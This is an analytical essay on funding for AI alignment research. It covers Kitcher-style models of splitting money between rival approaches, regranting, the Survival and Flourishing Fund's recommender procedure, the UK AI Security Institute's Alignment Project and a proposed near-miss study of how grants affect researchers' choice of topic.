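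Funding probably matters most for the small approaches. The *Shallow review* lists foundations, a wealthy individual and a British government agency as funders of Scientist AI, but no AI company. If these funders lost interest, the researchers would have few other places to do this work. Open Philanthropy's high bar for conceptual research and new ways of aligning superintelligence may therefore have affected the research agenda more than its stars for popular topics did, though nobody has measured either effect.

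### A test with award lists and near misses

A small team could start with funders' published lists of awards. It would sort each grant by approach from its title and summary, as Delaney and colleagues did with papers, but two people would sort the grants separately, without knowing who funded them. Grants that combine approaches could count partly towards each. The team should report the results by number of grants, number of people and amount of money, using both broad and narrow categories, so that nobody can choose only the grouping that suits their argument.

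Language models could do some of the sorting, with supervision. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used one to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title alone. But titles often don't reveal the method, and mistakes can be hard to spot. The *Shallow review* at first listed three papers by the company AE Studio under made-up titles, apparently because of a language model. The review also tried having a model build the categories from the papers, with poor results.

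The award lists would show whether a funder's interest in an approach rose before or after researchers' interest did. A funder whose interest rose first might have caused researchers' interest to rise, or might just have had good contacts who told it that researchers were about to take up the approach.

To separate these possibilities, the team would need confidential records of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. It could then calculate

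effect of the award = change among winners − change among near misses.

Suppose 40 per cent of winners, near misses and similar researchers who did not apply worked on interpretability before a funding call. Two years later, the figures are 70 per cent for winners, 60 per cent for near misses and 50 per cent for those who did not apply. The award accounts for 10 points of the winners' 30-point increase. Another 10 come from applying, or from whatever made people apply, and the last 10 reflect a trend across the field. Using differences between funders' budgets, as Myers did at the NIH, would make the comparison between winners and near misses more reliable.

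The team should also count leaving alignment as an outcome of its own, so that it does not mistake departures for changes of topic.

Different causes should also leave different traces in the data:

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Funders' preferences | Winners change approach more than near misses |
| Company hiring | Newcomers choose approaches with many job openings, with or without a grant |
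| Cheap tools | An approach grows after a tool's release, including among researchers without grants |
| Fashion | An approach keeps attracting newcomers after discouraging results |
| Good results | An approach grows after other teams confirm its findings and shrinks after failures |

Concentration will usually have several causes, and a funder may favour an approach because it has produced good results. Comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly missed funding would still show how much the money added.

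The main practical obstacle is the number of applicants. If half of the near misses work on an approach anyway, a study would need roughly 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference, and about 380 to detect a 10-point one. Neither Schmidt Sciences' first round nor the Alignment Project's was that large. The Long-Term Future Fund has made hundreds of grants, though not all for alignment, and presumably still has records of the people it turned down. Someone should preserve those records before the fund closes.

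## Funding rival approaches side by side

Funding two approaches to alignment can achieve more than funding one, even when the funder is sure which is the most promising. An approach's best researchers and projects usually get money first, so the last million dollars spent on the favourite may achieve less than the first million spent on its rival. The gain from funding both depends mostly on whether they could fail for the same reason.

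### When a second approach is worth paying for

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by building models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. In his story only model-building could have revealed the structure, so the chemists never find it, although each made a sensible choice. A planner would have moved some of them to models, because one more chemist with an X-ray photograph adds very little.

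The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between two approaches. If A gets n units and B gets m, their chances of success are

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^(n/20))

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^(m/20)).

A's chance can never pass 60 per cent and B's can never pass 30. Every 20 units close half of the remaining gap, so A has a 30 per cent chance with 20 units and a 45 per cent chance with 40. The funder needs only one approach to succeed:

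| Units for A and B | Outcomes are independent | B can succeed only where A does | Only one can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 80 and 20 | 63% | 56% | 71% |
| 60 and 40 | 63% | 52.5% | 75% |
| 40 and 60 | 59% | 45% | 71% |

With a 60/40 split, A has a 52.5 per cent chance of success and B a 22.5 per cent chance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.475 × 0.775, or about 63 per cent. If B works only in cases where A works too, spending on B does not raise the chance of at least one success, and the funder would have done better to put everything into A.

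Kitcher's formula has the same form as the one in this example. To simplify the algebra, he assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which makes 60/40 the best split. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 68/32.

Real approaches fall somewhere between these cases. Sparse autoencoders and lie detectors both rely on researchers being able to understand a model's internals, so one discovery could undermine both. Interpretability and an oversight method that never looks inside the model share fewer assumptions. The effective number of approaches does not capture this difference, so a funder also has to ask what each approach assumes.

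What other funders have already paid for also matters. If the field has put 100 units into A and none into B, ten more units for A raise the chance of success by about half a percentage point, while ten units for B raise it by 3.7 points if the outcomes are independent. A small funder can therefore do a lot of good by backing only a neglected approach, without balancing its own portfolio.

### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

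Kitcher thought that ambition could do some of the planner's work. Suppose that the discoverer of the structure wins a prize, and that everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. An ambitious chemist then compares

chance that the method succeeds ÷ number of people using it,

and some chemists leave the crowded method. If the 100 units in the example were researchers, about 77 would settle on A and 23 on B. That is too few on B by Kitcher's standard, but much better than none.

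Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's solution is for a laboratory head to move a whole group to the method, and a funder could do much the same by paying for a team. In alignment, incentives may even draw newcomers to approaches that are already popular, because the usual reward is a job and employers hire mostly for approaches they already pursue.

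Kitcher's model also assumes that researchers have a rough idea of each method's chances of success and of what their colleagues are doing. He defends this as an ordinary simplification. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* examines whether such assumptions are too unrealistic and finds that relaxing them can change the results considerably.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman identified another way a field can end up with too little variety. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he simulated scientists choosing between two methods, much as Holman and Bruner did but without a company. When all the scientists saw each other's results, they agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often. Unlucky early results could persuade everyone to drop the better method, leaving nobody to collect the data that would have corrected the mistake.

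Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which researchers largely abandoned for decades after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples. In his simulations, stubborn scientists and poor communication protected a group from this kind of mistake about equally well, but a group with both could stay divided for too long.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later narrowed the result, finding that communication did harm mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments, and two methods that were almost equally good. Otherwise, sharing results saved time with little loss of accuracy. Small areas of alignment research may well be hard in this way, but that is no reason for researchers to hide their results from one another. A funder can keep a second approach going more directly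 by paying a few people to continue with it after a disappointing year.

Another simulation, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that researchers who avoided approaches others had tried made far more progress than those who followed them. Critics later identified errors in that model, so it adds little to the case for variety.

### What spreading money costs

In the example, the first unit spent on an approach is the most productive, but real research groups need staff and equipment before they produce anything. If each approach needs 20 units to get started, spending everything on A gives a 56 per cent chance of success, the 60/40 split gives 53 per cent, and no split gives more than 54 per cent. A funder with a modest budget could easily create several groups that are all too small.

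A neglected approach may also have few good projects. If B's ceiling were 10 per cent instead of 30, and neither approach had start-up costs, the 60/40 split would give 56 per cent, slightly less than spending everything on A. Giving B about 12 units would still help, but the gain would be only half a percentage point, and a small error in the funder's estimates could erase it.

Time matters as well. For scientists choosing between two rival theories, Kitcher finds that dividing them is better if

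p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that the leading theory and its rival are true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. The value of having worked on the right theory from the start is u₁, and u₂ is the smaller value of testing both and settling the question later. If the leading theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true, its rival has a 40 per cent chance, and p is one half, then dividing the scientists is worthwhile as long as u₂ is more than 40 per cent of u₁.

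A short deadline removes the benefit of learning which approach is better and switching to it, because the answer would come too late to use. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years might therefore put u₂ close to zero. Funding two independent approaches would still give two chances of success, provided that both can produce results in time, which slow theoretical work may not.

### Separate budgets for each approach

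The simplest way to protect a small approach is to reserve a budget for it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) does this through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* introduces the programme's teams, whose specialties include category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. In such a programme, mathematical proposals compete with each other, so researchers do not have to persuade reviewers who prefer experiments on language models.

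Someone still has to list the approaches to fund, and an idea that fits none of them gets no money. A separate budget can also continue after the evidence for its approach has weakened, because the people who run the budget have reason to defend it. A funder could reduce both problems by keeping part of its money unassigned and reviewing the list every few years.

Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is trying to pursue several approaches at once. According to its launch announcement, most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A handful of research directors will choose their own topics and hire their own teams, in areas that may include scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory.

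Putting these teams in one organisation would let them exchange ideas more often. One team's partial result may fill a gap in another's, and teams that exchange ideas every six months would get only a few exchanges if superintelligence arrives soon. A large organisation can also afford the security that companies may demand before they share their best models.

However, the directors all report to Irving, and the organisation's bets share a commitment to theory and to automating research with AI. If that automation fails, several bets could fail together. Close contact might also produce the early agreement that Zollman warned about. Resolution's founders recognise the pull towards uniformity and hope that a culture of many bets will counter it. They also acknowledge that they may recruit experienced people whom other new organisations need, and that preferring experienced staff could leave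 fewer openings for newcomers.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant may do more for theory than any earlier one, but Coefficient is the only funder so far and could end support for all of these approaches.

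### Regranting

Regranting means giving several people separate budgets to award on their own judgment. An unusual proposal then needs one supporter instead of a majority. If each of ten regrantors has a 20 per cent chance of liking a proposal, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89,

while the chance that six or more do is below 1 per cent. The same sum also helps a bad proposal that one regrantor in five would mistake for a good one, so regranting is best suited to small grants, where mistakes are cheap.

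The 89 per cent figure depends on the regrantors thinking independently. If five of the ten follow the same friend's opinion, the group has only six independent opinions, and the chance falls to 74 per cent. A funder gains more by choosing regrantors from different parts of the field than by adding more from the same part.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines something like regranting with a slower review. Individual grantors can approve "speculation grants" before the main round ends. According to figures in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, these early grants came to about $7.7 million, of which only $0.59 million exceeded what the main round later recommended for the same organisations. The quick decisions seem to have held up well by this measure, although the $0.59 million comes entirely from seven organisations that the round also recommended and leaves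 out early grants to any applicants that the later evaluators rejected. Knowing who already had money may also have influenced the evaluators.

Some organisations regrant too. Resolution, for example, plans to spend a small part of its Coefficient money on outside research. That could help researchers who don't fit its own teams, though their funding would still come from the same foundation and pass through people with similar views.

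### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks several evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to value each application, and then combines their values without averaging them all into one score. The account by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes these steps:

1. The fund recruits the recommenders. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2025.
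2. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant's first dollar would do, and how that value falls as the applicant gets more money.
3. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. In each turn, it assigns some money to the application that the recommender values most, taking into account what each applicant has already received.
4. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, revise their estimates after the discussion, and run the calculation again.
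5. The funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money follows each person's judgment.
6. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

An invented round with three recommenders and $150,000 shows why taking turns matters. The numbers are the value that each person puts on an applicant's first and second $50,000:

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
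|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, first $50,000 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Interpretability, second $50,000 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Evaluations, first $50,000 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Evaluations, second $50,000 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Theory, first $50,000 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Theory, second $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3.3 |

Ana goes first and funds interpretability. Ben would have done the same, but interpretability now has $50,000 and he values its next $50,000 at only 6, so he funds evaluations. Chloe funds theory. A funder using the averages would have given $100,000 to interpretability, $50,000 to evaluations and nothing to theory.

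The fund says it favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about. This is close to giving every recommender a golden ticket for part of the budget. The limits are similar too. In the example, theory gets money only because somebody invited Chloe.

The 2025 round recommended $34.3 million. An outside analysis, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, estimates that 86 per cent went to AI, though much of that was for policy and advocacy. The fund divided its recommenders into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, one concerned with fairness and one with freedom. It also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values:

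| Source of the recommendation | Amount | The fund's advance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $15.0M | $6–12M |
| Freedom track | $14.0M | $2–4M |
| Fairness track | $1.8M | $2–4M |
| Simulated average | $3.6M | None given |

Recommenders often supported applications outside their own track, so the tracks did not work as separate budgets for separate topics. The three people on the freedom track directed almost as much money as the six on the main track, and some theoretical groups depended heavily on them. They recommended $1 million for PIBBSS, a group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, while the main track recommended $12,000 and the simulated average was zero. FAR.AI got most of its $919,000 from the simulated average. Averaging alone might still have funded PIBBSS, because each recommender takes into account what an applicant already has, and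 the $1 million from the freedom track may have lowered the simulated average.

Smaller theoretical projects received money from several tracks. The fund recommended $258,000 for research by John Wentworth, who complains that alignment researchers avoid the hard problems, and $244,000 for a network for agent foundations.

Almost $10 million of the 2025 total came as matching pledges, which the funder pays only if other donors also give. The fund wanted to attract more donors and make its grantees less dependent on it, and its algorithm favoured applicants who accepted these terms. Matching pledges made up 98 per cent of PIBBSS's recommendation. An approach that only a few evaluators like may have trouble finding other donors, so matching can partly undo the protection it gets from the rest of the procedure.

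### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest arm's-length fund in alignment, meaning that an independent body awards the backers' money. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million.

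The UK AI Security Institute set out to attract people from other fields, and its call for applications welcomed those "just beginning to explore" the subject. Its *Our priority research areas* presents the topics as questions for different disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. An economist could therefore start from a familiar question without first learning the field's own categories. The institute explains that some topics have longer entries because its staff and collaborators know them better, and that length is not a sign of importance.

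The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers judged each on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team. The published timetable allowed them one week, but the institute had set it before knowing how many applications would come in. The reviewers shortlisted 101, about one in eight.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Sponsors helped applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain how their projects would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board, separate from the sponsors, assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, about 60 per cent of the shortlist and 7 per cent of all applicants. The average award was roughly £450,000.

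This help probably matters most to newcomers, who may have a useful method but not know which alignment problem it suits. It also lets the institute's staff shape a project before anyone scores it. An applicant whose idea conflicts with the sponsor's view of the field has a strong reason to compromise.

The winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, a much wider range than most company programmes support. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another estimates the risk of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A third uses simulated data from particle physics to study how models learn, and the fourth examines whether corrective training can be trusted to remove bad behaviour.

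The funding terms suit slow research less well than the choice of topics suggests. Projects normally last six months to two years, with a default of one year, and the institute recommended only four to six months for those it funded directly. As in its Challenge Fund, it pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and it considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. It also expected work to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes questions from some applicants who pointed out that they could not recruit anyone that fast. A mathematician who needs to hire a postdoctoral researcher may lose several months of a one-year grant, whereas a group that already employs researchers can start at once.

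### What OpenAI's money bought

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the project's total funding and enough for roughly 12 average awards. Its argument for the gift resembles Kitcher's. The company thinks its own staff are best placed to do research that needs leading models and a lot of computing power, and it wants outsiders to pursue "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work", which would still be useful if today's main methods stopped improving.

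OpenAI also states that its money does not influence how the project selects grantees, and only lets the project fund more proposals that have already passed review. The dates support this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI's gift became public four months later. The topics also support it, since complexity theory and economics are far from the priorities of OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship.

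Companies that joined at the start could have had more influence. The project's rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria, so the project is partly a common pool and partly a group of funders choosing from the same proposals. That could help an unusual proposal, which needs only one funder to like it, but it separates funders from grant decisions less than most people would expect of an arm's-length fund. The institute also relies on AI companies for early access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they never comment on a grant.

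The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open that summer. The institute has since said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the project had meanwhile left to found Resolution. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, but neither the institute nor Resolution has publicly linked it to the change in plans.

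Many of the 60 grants will end in late 2026 or 2027. Without another round of funding, some of the economists and mathematicians who came to alignment through the project will probably return to their old subjects. Even with 16 or so backers, the pool depended on one host and a small team, which made it less secure than it looks.

### Whether several funders are really independent

Having several funders protects a field only if they make different mistakes. FAR.AI's main supporters may each have examined it separately and rightly concluded that it deserved funding. Or they may have asked the same few experts, in which case its long list of supporters is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

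There is some overlap among advisers. Three of the six recommenders in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* served again in 2025. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. Yoshua Bengio is also on the board, and LawZero, which he founded, won one of the project's grants. Neither the institute nor the government explained in their announcements how the project handled that connection. In such a small field, excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people who could judge the proposals, so publishing recusal rules is probably a better safeguard.

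Board members may share views as well as contacts. One adviser, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the search for provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" on UK AISI's website. The board also includes people who work on experiments and psychology, so one adviser's view doesn't show that they all agree. A funder could check for shared views by asking each adviser to rate the main approaches independently before the board meets.

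The choice of evaluators can greatly affect the size of a grant, even when the main funder is the same. In 2023, Tallinn was the largest funder of both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran at the same time with different recommenders. Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for the research group Timaeus, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders recommended $426,000. Three years later, Timaeus's leaders helped to found Resolution.

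The comparison is imperfect because the fund's recommenders already knew what Lightspeed had decided and could make up for a small award. Still, Timaeus might have grown much more slowly if Tallinn had used only Lightspeed's panel. One donor with two separate panels can support more varied research than two donors who follow the same advice.

A new platform could reduce that variety. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* invites donors to rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. The platform grew partly out of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure. It saves new donors a lot of work and leaves them in control of their own money. But if most of them trust the same evaluators, ten new donors may add very little variety.

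Donors' wealth can also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash on that scale could reduce funding from foundations, company programmes and company staff at the same time. Government money would be less exposed, which is one reason the loss of the Alignment Project's second round matters.

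### What the designs cost to run

Coefficient confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, and the grant was more than four times the Alignment Project's total budget. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its winners. Broad competitions take more time and effort, much of it from applicants.

Suppose each of the 800 applicants spent two days on a first application, and each of the 101 on the shortlist spent another ten days on a full proposal. That comes to about 2,600 working days, or 12 years of one person's work. Applicants would have spent about 43 days for every project that won, mostly on applications that failed. Some of that time may still have been useful to the unsuccessful applicants, as it may have been in Sweden.

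| Design | Main running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | Staff who understand each approach | New approaches have no budget |
| Regranting | Checks for conflicts of interest | Regrantors may fund people they know |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure | Several recommenders' time | The choice of recommenders decides a great deal |
| Arm's-length pool | Staff, reviewers and applicants' time | The host may stop |
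| One large organisation with many teams | One detailed investigation | One leadership and often one funder |

Regranting is probably the cheapest way to make small grants, because a regrantor who already knows an applicant can decide after a conversation. The savings shrink if the funder has to check every grant for personal ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure makes better use of expensive evaluators, since one round in 2025 produced recommendations for 89 organisations, but it would be a slow way to award a single $20,000 grant.

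Funders could save applicants time by accepting the same application form and sharing the proposals they receive. If each funder kept its own panel and hid its scores from the others until all had decided, a researcher could write one proposal and still get several independent judgments of it.
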